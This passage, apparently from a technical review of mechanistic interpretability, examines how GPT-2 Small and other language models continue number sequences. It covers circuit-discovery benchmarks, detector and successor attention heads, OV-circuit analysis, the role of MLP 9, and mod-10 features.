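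Another way to save time is to discard heads before path patching begins. Andersen and colleagues score each head by its weights and by how much its activations differ between original and corrupted prompts. This reduced the number of heads to search by 56% on average and the running time by 60% to 93%. However, it may discard number detectors, because a head that only marks numbers scores close to zero if the corruption replaces numbers with other numbers.

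*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared such methods on four tasks, including addition and subtraction. It measured faithfulness, or how much of the full model's behaviour a circuit reproduces, over a range of circuit sizes. One score rewards components that help the model give the right answer. The other measures the distance from the full model's behaviour, so components with negative effects count too. The hackathon's two rankings differ in a similar way. A list of heads with positive effects can help explain how the model succeeds, but it leaves out part of what the model computes.

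EAP-IG did best on average. On the distance score, where 0 is a perfect match, it reached 0.00 for arithmetic in Llama-3.1 8B, while random circuits scored 0.75. Exact patching of single edges did not always beat the estimates. It scored 0.02 for the names task in GPT-2 but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5, where EAP-IG scored 0.02, possibly in part because Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for the slower method. They also point out that the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many together, as the four-head example illustrates. Methods that select whole heads and MLPs scored worse than those that select edges, partly because the benchmark counts each component as all of its outgoing edges. GPT-2 Small got none of the addition problems right, so the benchmark has no arithmetic circuit for it.

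In a competition built on this benchmark, one team resampled the training prompts many times and discarded edges whose effect changed sign between samples (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). Its distance scores mostly matched or slightly beat the best earlier ones, but it did worse on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, scoring 0.45 against 0.14 for EAP-IG. The same kind of resampling could show whether the −0.08 for head 7.11 holds across number sequences or comes from a few of them.

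### Selecting on one set of prompts and confirming on another

A search over hundreds of heads will turn up some that look important only by chance on the prompts tested. Gandikota and colleagues therefore used three separate sets of input pairs. They patched each of 1,152 heads on 200 pairs and ranked the heads by effect. To decide how many to keep, they patched the top 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 heads together on another 100 pairs. They then tested the selected heads on 500 new pairs and compared the results with those from patching the same number of random heads in the same layers. In one experiment, patching 16 selected heads changed the model's answer to the predicted one in 85.9% of cases, compared with at most 0.1% for random heads.

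Lan and colleagues' dataset would be hard to split this way because it has only eight number sequences, so a held-out set could contain new names but hardly any new numbers.

Faithfulness is also an imperfect criterion for choosing circuits, because the more faithful of two circuits sometimes performs worse on held-out prompts. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found this among circuits of the same size from the same method, using 1,680 searches (four methods, each run 30 times on 14 tasks with 100 discovery prompts per run). Lan and colleagues' pruning uses the same kind of measure as its performance score, so a circuit scoring 81% is not necessarily better than a rejected one scoring 79%.

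A confirmed circuit may not be the only one. Chen and colleagues penalized reusing edges and found two circuits for the names task in GPT-2, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both gave the right answer every time but shared only 96 edges. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a different outcome for circuits that process whether something is alive. After removing the first circuit, the researchers reran the same search in four models and found almost nothing that worked. They acknowledge that another search objective might have found a backup, and Chen and colleagues did use one designed to find alternatives. A number head's absence from a pruned circuit is therefore weak evidence that it plays no part.

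Automation has so far helped more with selecting heads than with identifying what they do. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) prunes a Llama model automatically, but the researchers then used direct logit attribution and attention scores to assign roles to the surviving heads. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that explaining a circuit still largely requires human analysis, and introduces a benchmark to test whether AI agents can do this analysis instead.

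## Testing whether a head detects numbers

A head that detects numbers should behave differently when words replace the numbers, and one that detects order should behave differently when the numbers are out of order. Lan and Barez ran the second test on heads 1.5 and 4.4, and the result is the best direct evidence that either head is a detector. The case for heads 0.1, 7.11 and 8.11 is weaker, because they may respond to repeated words or move information of any kind.

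### The out-of-order test

With ordinary sentence prompts, heads 1.5 and 4.4 have similar attention patterns, in which numerals attend to earlier numerals and number words to earlier number words. To test whether order mattered, Lan and Barez put months in calendar order and numerals in random order in the same prompt. In head 1.5, numerals still attended to numerals and months to months, but in head 4.4 only the months attended to each other.

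Putting the numerals in random order does not change their type or spacing. Head 1.5 therefore seems to need only tokens of the same type, whereas head 4.4 needs something more. The result for 4.4 is also evidence against it attending a fixed number of tokens back, since such a head would have the same pattern whether or not the numerals were in order. In another prompt, where the months and the numerals were each in order, both heads attended to numerals as well as months, so the presence of months does not stop 4.4 from attending to numerals. Lan and Barez call 1.5 a "similar member" detection head and 4.4 a detector of adjacent sequence members.

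"Adjacent" could mean two things here. A QK part scores one pair of tokens at a time, so the simplest mechanism would give a high score whenever the earlier token is one less than the later one. A head with this mechanism would attend from the "6" to the "5" in "5 9 2 6", even though the sequence is out of order. The head might instead respond only when neighbouring members of the sequence are consecutive, in which case it would not attend to that "5". The published heatmaps may not distinguish the two mechanisms, because they average attention over many prompts. If the random order varied between prompts, the position of each number's predecessor also varied, and the average would look weak everywhere. Always placing the predecessor three numbers back would avoid this problem. Descending sequences would show whether direction matters too.

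It is also unclear how general the "type" in head 1.5 is. Lan and Barez found that names do not attend to names, so they concluded that neither head detects similarity in general. Mikhail L and colleagues had earlier called the early heads "similarity detection" heads and saw names attend to names. They found this effect strongest in head 1.5, but described it as relatively weak. Both groups were reading heatmaps, so they may disagree only about how strong attention must be to count. Names are the only unordered category Lan and Barez give as an example. Lists of colours or animals would be a better test of whether head 1.5 responds specifically to things that come in a sequence.

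### Repeated words and head 0.1

Wang and colleagues labeled head 0.1 using a task unrelated to numbers. They generated sequences of 100 random tokens, repeated each sequence once, and measured how much each token in the second half attended to its earlier copy. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three with the highest scores. Since the tokens were random, neither head needed names or sentences to find a duplicate.

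Head 0.1 is therefore most naturally interpreted as a general duplicate-token head in the number prompts too, since the words around the numbers repeat even though the numbers do not. Lan and Barez noticed no effect of 0.1 specific to sequence members. The head may help the model recognise that the sentences follow a pattern, which would make it useful for the task without making it a number detector. Prompts that keep the numbers but repeat no other words would test this. If 0.1 stopped mattering on those prompts, its contribution would have come from the repeated wording.

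However, the random-token test can miss more specialised heads. Head 0.10 did not stand out on this test, but Wang and colleagues found that in ordinary text it attends from a repeated name to the earlier occurrence. The test could also miss a head that detects duplicates only among numbers.

A head may also attend to numbers because it is an induction head, which attends to the token that came after an earlier occurrence of the current token. In "Adam is 1. Bob is 2. Claire is", the two earlier occurrences of "is" precede "1" and "2", so an induction head can attend from the final "is" to both numbers without detecting that they are numbers. Wang and colleagues measured induction on the same repeated sequences by averaging each head's attention from a token to the one after its earlier copy. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 scored among the top five. Mikhail L and colleagues noticed head 5.5's induction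 pattern in their sentence prompts and thought the head was probably continuing "is" with a number.

Induction may not even require exact repetition. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability articles, discusses "fuzzy" induction in its description of HeadVis, a tool for browsing attention heads. Fuzzy induction matches features of tokens instead of the tokens themselves, so two different names could count as a match. But even this looser form does not explain head 1.5 very well. If the "2" matched the earlier "1", an induction head would attend to the full stop after the "1", whereas in head 1.5 the "2" attends to the "1" itself.

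### Heads 7.11 and 8.11

Lan and Barez call head 7.11 a "last token sequence detection head". They hypothesise that heads 1.5 and 4.4 identify the sequence members, and that 7.11 uses this information to recognise a consecutive sequence and give more weight to its two most recent members. Head 7.11 then passes the result to head 9.1, whose output favours the next number. Under this hypothesis, 7.11 is a detector because it recognises order, but it attends from the last position, as a mover does.

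Head 7.11 also has a mixed attention pattern. At most positions it attends to the token just before, so Lan and Barez compare it to a previous-token head. But at the final "in" of their sentence prompts, it attends most strongly to the sequence members, especially the recent ones, rather than to the preceding token, "born". On random tokens, the two strongest previous-token heads were 4.11 and 2.2, not 7.11. Lan and Barez suggest that 7.11 may be putting the identified members in order for the last token, or detecting where in the sentence the next member should appear.

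Mikhail L and colleagues grouped heads 7.11 and 8.11 together and proposed that both boost certain numbers and move them to the last token. They considered the alternative that the heads attend a fixed distance back, but thought their results on bare sequences counted against it. They also considered that each head might prefer a particular number wherever it appears, since different heads seemed to attend to different digits in their plot.

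The "A is A" prompt was a control to test whether the heads needed numbers or only the pattern "X is Y". It repeated the sentence four times and ended with "A is", which the model should complete with "A". The corrupted version ended with "B is", and the model predicted "B". Most of the important heads differed from those in the number prompts. Heads 7.11 and 8.11 behaved similarly in both, but the early similarity heads did not reappear.

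The control suggests that heads 7.11 and 8.11 have a more general role. It also gives some evidence that the early heads are more specific, because a general similarity detector would have had plenty of identical letters to match. Mikhail L and colleagues used only one such prompt because each one needed a predictable answer and a corruption that reliably made a different answer more likely. "A" also isn't an ideal example of a token that belongs to no sequence, because it is the first letter of the alphabet.

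A head can attend from the last position to a number without copying the number there. In the circuit for names, the S-Inhibition Heads, which turn the Name Movers away from "John", attend from the last position to the second "John" with an average weight of 0.51. But they affect the answer mainly by writing the position of the first "John", not by copying the name. Head 7.11 could similarly write the position of the latest number and leave 9.1 to copy the number itself. In that case, 7.11 would be neither a detection head nor a mover head as defined earlier.

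### What attention patterns leave out

Most of the evidence so far comes from attention patterns, which show neither what a head writes nor whether any later component uses it. Patterns can also be misleading. In a prompt that began "One is 1", Mikhail L and colleagues found that head 10.7 attended unusually strongly to the number word "Five" near the end. They suspected that the head was competing with heads that attend to digits, but found no further evidence for this, and the pattern disappeared when they wrote "one" in lowercase.

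Finding out what a head writes requires a separate test. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) describes one for a small transformer trained on arithmetic with variables. The researchers recorded which tokens each head attended to, then measured how much the head amplified each kind of information about those tokens. In the first layer, groups of heads attended to particular variables and amplified the variable's identity by a factor of about 15, compared with about 5 for other information. Heads in the second layer mostly amplified the variable's numerical value. The attention patterns alone would not have shown which heads carried a variable's name and which carried its value. For head 1.5, the same test would compare how much the head amplifies a number's type with how much it amplifies the number's value.

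There is some evidence about the output of 1.5 from a survey of all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a second network to rewrite the output of each attention layer as a combination of a few learned directions, called features. A feature's direction has a separate segment for each head in the layer, so they estimated the share of feature $i$ that belongs to head $k$ from the lengths of these segments:

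$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

They then inspected the ten features with the largest share for each head. For head 1.5, all ten related to succession or to pairs of things. This suggests that the head writes information relevant to sequences, and perhaps more than a marker that a number is present. But a head's main role may fill the top ten and leave out less prominent ones, and Kissane and colleagues estimate that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles. The list also doesn't show which features later heads use when the model counts.

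The attention scores also need explaining. Head 1.5 is in layer 1, so it reads vectors that are still close to the original token vectors, and one could run pairs of tokens through its QK part and tabulate the scores. A head that detects numerals as a type should give high scores to nearly all pairs of them, while one that detects ordered neighbours should score "3" highly with "2" but not with "7". In a related analysis, *Beyond Components* (2025) splits the QK parts of heads 9.1, 6.9 and 5.5 into separate directions and measures how each affects attention on a task where GPT-2 must choose a number greater than a given one. It suggests that some directions may reflect a token's position and others its type. The analysis does not cover heads 1.5 or 4.4, where the distinction between position, type and order matters most for the claim that a head detects numbers.

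### Swapping type and order separately

Researchers can test what a detector contributes by changing one property of its output at a time and seeing whether the rest of the model still works. Wang and colleagues did this for the S-Inhibition Heads, which might have been passing on either the repeated name or its position. They replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which one or both signals pointed to the wrong person. Both signals mattered, but position mattered more. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.77 with the name signal reversed, to −0.99 with the position signal reversed, and to −3.16 with both reversed.

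Patching the duplicate-token and induction heads, which supply this information, from sentences with altered positions produced a drop at least 88% as large as patching the S-Inhibition Heads. When the names changed but the positions stayed the same, the drop was less than 8% as large. Patching gives much stronger evidence of what a detector writes than an attention pattern does, because it shows which part of the detector's output affects the answer.

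A similar experiment on number heads could use months, which differ from numerals in type but can also be in order. If the prompt contains "1 2 3 4" between other words, the experimenter would replace one head's output at the four number positions with its output from another prompt that has the same wording but different sequence members. The table gives the results expected from idealised heads. No study has reported these results.

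| Source of the replacement | Type detector | Order detector | Head that carries the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| "6 7 8 9" | Little change | Little change | Performance falls |
| "8 1 12 5" | Little change | Performance falls | Performance falls |
| "June July August September" | Performance falls | Little change | Performance falls |
| "August January December May" | Performance falls | Performance falls | Performance falls |

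The real results would probably be less clear. If head 1.5 writes the same signal for any member of an ordered sequence, replacing the numbers with months may have little effect, and the test would need ordinary words instead. Head 4.4 might write a different signal for ordered months than for ordered numerals.

Lan and Barez's pruning roughly corresponds to the second row, so the harm from removing head 1.5 does not fit a head that only detects type. The comparison is loose because they replaced the output at every position and had already ablated many other heads. Their out-of-order test did separate type from order, but it recorded only changes in attention, not changes in the answer.

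### Tracing the signal into later heads

A useful detector has to change something downstream. The path patching described earlier can show that head 1.5 affects head 7.11, but the meaning of that effect depends on which of 7.11's three inputs changes. The query determines what 7.11 looks for, the keys determine which tokens match, and the values determine what it copies from those tokens.

Wang and colleagues' version of path patching can isolate each input. Applied to the keys of 7.11, it would work like this:

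1. Run the original and corrupted prompts and save all the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the output of 1.5 taken from the corrupted prompt. Hold every other head at its original output, but let the MLPs recompute, and record the keys that 7.11 would receive.
3. Run the original prompt once more, replacing only the keys of 7.11 with the recorded ones, and measure the change in the logit difference.

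Head 1.5 writes its proposed mark at the number tokens, so it can affect 7.11 at the last position only through the keys or values at those tokens. If later heads use the mark to locate numbers, corrupting the keys should make 7.11 attend less to them. If the effect comes through the values instead, corrupting those should change the information 7.11 moves but not where it attends. By the same reasoning, 7.11's output at the last position should affect 9.1 mainly through 9.1's query.

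Testing the inputs separately is useful because their effects can oppose each other. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 appeared to influence the S-Inhibition Heads through both keys and values, but in opposite directions. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports a clearer case from a task where the model must name an object's colour. Duplicate-token and induction heads had their biggest effect through the values of the heads that carry information to the last position. A number detector could work the same way, in which case its signal would be part of what the mover carries.

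This work is only partly done for the number heads. Lan and Barez's circuit diagrams split heads into queries, keys and values, but they explain the edges from 1.5 and 4.4 without distinguishing between these inputs, saying only that 7.11 obtains information about sequence tokens from the two heads. They also do not report how the attention of 7.11 changes when the signal from 1.5 or 4.4 is missing. Wang and colleagues did check this for names. When they patched the path from the S-Inhibition Heads to the Name Movers' queries, the Name Movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

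### Blocking chosen attention links

Path patching changes what one head passes to another. A different intervention blocks attention from one token to another within a single head, for example from the "2" to the "1", by setting that attention score to minus infinity before the softmax. The corresponding attention weight becomes zero, and the softmax distributes the head's attention among the remaining tokens. This tests whether the attention seen in a heatmap affects the answer.

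In the invented example with Adam, Bob and Claire, the detector at the "2" put 0.5 of its attention on the "1", 0.3 on the "2" and 0.2 on other words. If we block the link to the "1", the weight on the "2" becomes 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, and the mark at the "2" weakens from 0.8 to 0.6. The detector still marks both tokens as numbers, but the mark at the "2" is now no stronger than the mark at the "1". The mover and the successor head therefore no longer attend more to the most recent number, and each puts about 0.42 of its attention on each number. The logit of "2" becomes 8.3 and that of "3" becomes 6.2, so the model answers "2".

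In the real model, blocking attention between numerals in head 4.4 would show whether the head's attention to ordered neighbours helps the prediction. Blocking attention between other words in the same head would be a sensible control. In head 7.11, one could separately block attention from the last token to the numbers and attention from every other token to its predecessor. If only the first change harmed the prediction, the previous-token pattern would be incidental to counting. Neither Lan and Barez nor Mikhail L and colleagues report such an experiment, so it remains unknown which of these two patterns the model relies on to continue a sequence.

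## Testing whether a head copies a number or its successor

A head that attends from the final "in" to the "5" could write "5" at the last position, or "6", or nothing numerical. The attention pattern looks the same in all three cases because the difference lies in the OV part. For this reason, *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) calls a head "successor-like" when it has a certain attention pattern, without assuming that it increments. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that the pattern expected of successor heads differs between models. To find out whether a head copies or increments, researchers usually read its OV part from the weights.

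### Reading the OV part from the weights

The OV part turns one vector into another, so we can give it the vector of any token and see which tokens its output favours. The test by Gould and colleagues, outlined earlier, takes the initial vector $e_t$ of a token $t$ through the first MLP, the head's OV matrix and the unembedding matrix:

$$\text{logits}(t) = \text{MLP}_0(e_t)\,W_{OV}\,W_U$$

This path is called the effective OV circuit. Repeating the calculation for every number gives a table with input tokens as rows and output tokens as columns. A head that copies numbers has its highest values on the diagonal, where the input and output are the same. A successor head has its highest values one column to the right of the diagonal.

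Elhage and colleagues' original version of the test left out the first MLP (MLP 0). Including it seems to help because this MLP partly completes the embedding. Lan and colleagues suggest that MLP 0 acts as a "further embedding" in GPT-2 Small, and *Improving Transformers with Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention* (2024) reports better results with the MLP's output than with the raw embedding when examining what a few heads do to nouns.

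Because of the extra step, the first MLP might do the incrementing and the head might only pass on the result. Gould and colleagues checked this in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. They applied the tuned lens, a trained version of the logit lens, to the output of the first MLP. It gave the successor for fewer than 1% of tokens, and often gave a common next word instead, such as "morning" after "Sunday". So the first MLP does not increment, though this check did not cover later MLPs.

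A head in layer 9 also never receives exactly the vector that this test gives it, because eight more layers have added to that vector by then. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) used the weights of each head in Llama-3.1 8B to score it for operations such as copying, then compared these scores with the head's outputs on short prompts. For copying, the correlation was 0.76 when the head attended only to the relevant token and 0.73 when it attended normally. The correlations for most other operations changed similarly little, but the one for naming the last letter of a word fell from 0.67 to 0.36. The method also identified fewer operations in early layers, which may not yet work in terms of output tokens, so it is a poor way to test an early detector such as head 1.5.

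### Two rules for counting a success

Lan and colleagues define a head's successor score as the percentage of tested numbers for which the next number is among the head's five highest logits in the whole vocabulary. The copy score is the percentage for which the number itself is among the top five, as Wang and colleagues did with names. The calculation starts from the residual stream after the first MLP in a real prompt, so it also includes whatever the layer 0 heads have added.

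Gould and colleagues instead compared the successor only with other tokens of the same class. For the input "Monday", the logit of "Tuesday" must be higher than the logit of every other day, including "Monday". They tested eight classes: the numbers 1 to 200, number words up to "twenty", "first" to "tenth", days, months, abbreviated days, abbreviated months, and the letters of the alphabet. "Monday" follows "Sunday" and "January" follows "December", but "A" does not follow "Z". They classed a head as a successor head if it passed this test for more than half the tokens.

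The two rules can disagree in both directions. The table gives three invented heads, each tested on the input "4".

| Head | Five highest tokens | Highest number | Copy, top five | Successor, top five | Successor, within class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "5", "6", "7", "4", "8" | "5" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | "4", "5", "6", "3", "7" | "4" | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | "th", "years", "percent", "votes", "ths" | "5" | No | No | Yes |

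Head B mainly copies numbers, yet it gets a perfect succession score under the top-five rule. Head C ranks the right number above other numbers but below ordinary words. In a sentence prompt, it would raise the logit difference, which compares only two numbers, but do little to make the model answer with a number.

Thresholds also vary. Elhelo and Geva usually looked for the target among the top ten tokens in GPT-2 XL and the top 25 in Llama-3.1, and they classified a head as implementing an operation if it succeeded on 15% of the pairs. For copying in GPT-2 XL, they accepted only the top token. A head could easily meet their criteria for incrementing years but fall far short of Gould and colleagues' threshold.

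### Scores and outputs of head 9.1

Head 9.1 is the main candidate for a successor head in GPT-2 Small. In sentence prompts, it attends strongly from the last position to the most recent number and hardly at all to earlier ones, unlike head 7.11, which gives them some attention. The QK circuit of 9.1 therefore selects the number the model has to increment.

Lan and colleagues report that head 9.1 had a successor score of 87.37% for the numerals from 1 to 97, the highest of any head in the model, against an average of 3.29%. For number words, it scored 90.63%, against an average of 2.97%. But its copy score for numerals was also high, at 59%. Lan and colleagues later labeled head 20.17 in Llama-2-7B a successor head too.

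The two scores add up to more than 100% because a single number can pass both tests. If both scores cover the same numerals, the number and its successor must both have been in the top five for at least 46% of them (87.37 + 59 − 100). The scores don't show which of the two had the higher logit. For the input "78", the top three tokens were "79", "80" and "81", so the successor had a higher logit than the number itself. Averaging the successor's logit minus the number's own logit over all inputs would show whether 9.1 is closer to invented head A or to head B. This measure would also match how these studies score the model's answers.

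The outputs for "78" suggest that head 9.1 also favours numbers beyond the successor. Mikhail L and colleagues had noticed this when they listed the head's top five tokens for each digit. These were often the next number or a higher one, though sometimes a lower one. They concluded that 9.1 might be a "next" head as well as a copying head. They planned to measure a "next" score but did not get to it.

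With words, 9.1 changes the type of the token. For "six" its top outputs were "seventh", "eighth" and "seven", and for "August" they were "ighth", "eighth" and "ninth". August is the eighth month, so the head seems to output both the month's rank in the year and the next rank. Lan and colleagues found no sign that 9.1 turns months into months. It turned a month into the next rank, such as "February" into "third", in 31.25% of cases, and no other head did this. The absence of months from its outputs is puzzling because GPT-2 Small continues "May June July August" with "September" and needs 9.1 to do it well. Either a later component turns the rank into a month, or 9.1 raises "September" too little to put it in the top five but enough to affect the comparison with "August". Gould and colleagues' rule would distinguish these possibilities, since it compares months only with months.

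### What the 0.81 correlation measures

For head 9.1, Mikhail L and colleagues also plotted the attention from the last position to each number in their digit sequences against how strongly the head's output pointed in that number's own direction. The correlation was 0.81, which they took as a sign that 9.1 "is detecting numbers".

The measurement is really about what the head writes. If $a_S$ is the attention paid to token $S$, and $u_S$ is the token's column in the unembedding matrix, the amount on the vertical axis is

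$$y_S = a_S\,(x_S W_{OV} \cdot u_S)$$

The attention weight appears on both axes. If the bracket equals 5 for every number, the OV part copies all numbers equally well, and attention weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 give outputs of 0.5, 1.0 and 3.5, a perfect correlation. The result would be the same if the head attended to whichever token was four places back. A high correlation is therefore evidence that the head copies numbers, as a mover head does. To be evidence that the head detects numbers, the plot would also have to include words and show that the head attends to them less.

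Correlation also doesn't measure the size of an effect. The correlation was even higher for months, at 0.93, although Lan and colleagues found that head 9.1 did not output months. Both findings can be true if the head writes a little of each month in proportion to its attention, but never enough to outrank "eighth" and "ninth". The plot also doesn't test incrementing, because its vertical axis measures the head's output along the direction of the attended number, and a test of incrementing would need the direction of the next number.

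### Head 9.1 or MLP 9

Lan and colleagues attribute most of the incrementing to MLP 9, which comes directly after head 9.1 in the same layer. The model might not need an MLP for this if 9.1 itself turns "5" into "6", but they suggest that 9.1 may only boost the answer or act as a backup. Their main evidence comes from the logit lens. In most prompts, the top token after MLP 8 is the last member of the sequence or another member, and the top token after MLP 9 is the right answer. The table gives the number of sentence prompts that follow this pattern, out of 1,536 for each task.

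| Task | Prompts that fit | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 1,531 (99.67%) | The right answer, "5" or "7", is already top after MLP 8 |
| Number words | 1,396 (90.89%) | "seven" is top after MLP 8, or "10" is top after MLP 9 and "ten" after MLP 10 |
| Months | 1,495 (97.33%) | "September" is already top after MLP 8 |

For the bare sequence "six seven eight nine", the top predicted token is "10" from MLP 9 until MLP 11 changes it to "ten". The model apparently computes the right quantity before the right form. Because of cases like this, Lan and colleagues think several components share the computation, with MLP 9 among the most important.

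However, the published readings cannot separate the effect of MLP 9 from that of head 9.1. Each reading is taken after an MLP, and all the heads in layer 9 write to the residual stream between the readings after MLP 8 and MLP 9, so the MLP, head 9.1, or both could have changed the top token. Looking only at the top token also hides gradual changes. Lan and colleagues print the top three tokens for four prompts, and in all four the next member of the sequence was already in second place after MLP 8, once as "11" where the answer was "eleven". Something before layer 9 had therefore already raised the successor, and layer 9 only had to move it up one place.

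Ablation shows that MLP 9 matters, but not that it increments the number. Replacing MLP 9's output in the intact model lowered performance by 71.3 points on numerals and by about 84 points on number words and months, whereas removing head 9.1 lowered it by only 8.8 points on numerals. This difference seems to suggest that MLP 9 does the incrementing, but performance would also fall sharply if the head wrote "6" and MLP 9 amplified it. MLP 0 was almost as important for numerals (62.6 points), although nobody proposes that it finds the next number.

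Mikhail L and colleagues tested this more directly by deleting layers from GPT-2 Small and joining the rest, in experiments they describe as curiosity rather than rigorous work. With layers 8, 10 and 11 and the attention heads of layer 9 deleted, the model did even better on "1 2 3 4" and still did fairly well on similar sequences. Head 9.1 was among the deleted parts, so MLP 9 can probably increment without it, at least in a bare sequence. In a sentence prompt, the model may still need 9.1 to move the number to the last position. They also found that neither 9.1 nor MLP 9 could continue sequences without the earlier layers.

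In single-neuron patching, neuron 934 in MLP 9 and neuron 1721 in MLP 10 stood out, and restoring neuron 1721 recovered more than 0.2 of the logit difference. Neuron 1721 also activates strongly near numbers in ordinary text. The experiments did not establish what either neuron writes, so the two could be incrementing the number or only detecting that a number belongs in the answer.

The easiest further test is to read the residual stream between the layer 9 heads and MLP 9, and report the logits of "5" and "6" separately. If "6" already leads there, the heads changed "5" to "6". If "5" still leads, MLP 9 made the change, possibly by amplifying what head 9.1 wrote. To rule out amplification, one could remove the part of 9.1's output that points towards "6", but only from the input to MLP 9, and let the MLP recompute. An MLP that increments would still write "6", provided the "5" had reached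 it, while one that amplifies would mostly stop writing "6". The head might encode "6" in other directions too, so if the MLP still wrote "6", the case against amplification would be more convincing if the experimenter had first confirmed that the edit removed all trace of "6" from the head's contribution.

The idea that 9.1 is a backup needs a different test. Head 9.1 runs before MLP 9, so its output cannot change in response to ablating the MLP. But the MLP could compensate for the loss of the head. If ablating 9.1 makes MLP 9 contribute more to "6" over "5", that would explain why removing the head has so little effect in the intact model. Neither Lan and colleagues nor Mikhail L and colleagues report these measurements.

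### Successor heads in a range of models

Gould and colleagues began with a simpler task than continuing a sequence, in which the model only has to increment one token. Pythia-1.4B completes "If this is 1, the next is" with "2", and when "January" replaces "1", it answers "February". Lan and colleagues object that a successor head is not enough to continue a sequence, since it would answer "2 4" with "5".

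Gould and colleagues used their within-class rule to find successor heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. Such heads are common but not universal, since they describe GPT-2 Large as having none. They are also rare within a model. In Pythia-1.4B, the best head, 12.0, has a successor score eight times as high as the next best. In the two model families whose training they could follow, they saw no consistent abrupt change like the one that accompanies the appearance of induction heads.

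The researchers left Roman numerals out of the original eight and used them to test the heads on an unfamiliar class. Many successor heads incremented these too, including those in all the Pythia models tested, which had at least a billion parameters. The original Llama-7B did not do well. If a head can increment "VII" without having been selected for it, its high score is unlikely to come from the choice of test tokens.

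#### A shared index

One matrix can turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "3" into "4" more economically if the two inputs have something in common. Gould and colleagues proposed that the vector of a token after the first MLP is the sum of two parts, one for its place in the sequence and one for the kind of sequence:

$$\text{MLP}_0(e_t) \approx v_{\text{index}} + v_{\text{domain}}$$

"February" would then be the sum of an index, "second", and a domain, "month". To test this in Pythia-1.4B, they trained two linear maps, one to extract each part, with the constraint that the parts add up to the original vector. They then combined the index of one token with the domain of another. For example, the index of "February" and the domain of "one" should give "two". On 500 held-out token pairs, the combined vector always decoded to the right token.

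They then took the index from Roman numerals, which were not in the maps' training data. Combining the index of "VII" with the domain of "January" gave "July", and most of the other numerals up to "XII" worked too. The exceptions were "I", "V" and "X", which are also letters. "I" behaved like 9 because it is the ninth letter of the alphabet. In informal tests, the index of "triangle" came out as 3 and that of "week" as 7, which suggests that the index is not limited to ordered lists.

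The combined vectors worked less well as inputs to the successor head. If they were equivalent to natural ones, the head should turn a "July" built from "VII" into "August". On the held-out pairs, the head's top output was correct 90% of the time, but only 12.5% of the time for Roman numerals. Some wrong outputs were themselves Roman numerals, so the map for the index had carried over some information about the original class. The first test missed this because the decoder ignored that information. The classes share an index, but the researchers had not fully separated it from the class.

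### Mod-10 features

To find out what the index consists of, Gould and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the first MLP's output vectors. Kissane and colleagues used the same kind of network to split attention outputs into features. Most of the training tokens were numbers from 0 to 500. For each number, Gould and colleagues removed one feature at a time and noted which removal most reduced the probability of the successor.

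Numbers with the same last digit tended to depend on the same feature. For example, the most important feature for "3" was usually also the most important for "23" and "93". Within each group of numbers sharing a last digit, an average of 58.5% had the same most important feature. Gould and colleagues call these mod-10 features because they track the remainder when a number is divided by 10. When they passed the feature for 3 alone through the successor head, the head favoured numbers that end in 4.

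The features also apply to some other classes of token. The feature for 2 is present in "32" and "172", and also in "February", "second" and "twelve". This helps explain how one head can increment several kinds of token.

#### Checking the features

Features found by an autoencoder can reflect the method more than the model, so Gould and colleagues looked for the same structure in other ways.

They first trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the last digit of a number from its vector. The directions the probe learned resembled the mod-10 features, with an average cosine similarity of 0.71, where 1 means identical directions. Although the probe was trained only on numerals, it predicted the right remainder for 94 of 102 tokens of other types, including number words, months and Roman numerals. The eight errors were "January", "December", "Friday", "Saturday", "Sunday", "V",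 "X" and "XV".

As a second check, the researchers ablated each neuron in the first MLP in turn and selected the 16 whose removal most impaired incrementing. Many of these neurons fired at regular intervals along the number line, and the most common interval was 10. The researchers found similar periodic patterns in the autoencoder results for Pythia-2.8B and a version of GPT-2 Medium.

Probes were trained for every divisor from 2 to 25 to see whether 10 was special. Several others worked, which is partly unavoidable because a number's last digit also determines its remainder after division by 2 or 5. The probes for 7, 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23 did worst. The probe for 10 generalised best to other types of token, even those with natural cycles of their own. It got ten of the twelve months right, compared with eight for the probe for 12. It also got four of the seven days of the week right, while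 the probe for 7 got none.

The model therefore seems to treat months and days as numbered items in a decimal system. January and November have the same remainder modulo 10, as do February and December. The feature for 1 behaves like "November" and the feature for 2 like "February", so "January" and "December" have no feature. These were the two months on which the probe failed.

#### Editing numbers by vector arithmetic

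If the head really uses these features, exchanging one for another should change its answer in a predictable way. To turn "fifth" into "seventh", Gould and colleagues subtracted the feature for 5 from its vector and added the feature for 7:

$$\text{MLP}_0(e_{\text{fifth}}) - k f_5 + k f_7$$

The factor $k$ scales the change according to how much of the feature for 5 the original vector contains. The changed vector then goes through the successor head, and the test succeeds if "eighth" has the highest logit of the words from "first" to "tenth", as it did in this case.

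When the new digit was higher than the old one, the edit worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% of cases for months. These rates are somewhat favourable because the researchers chose the scaling by trying several values and keeping one that changed the number without changing its class. Months needed twice the scaling of the other classes.

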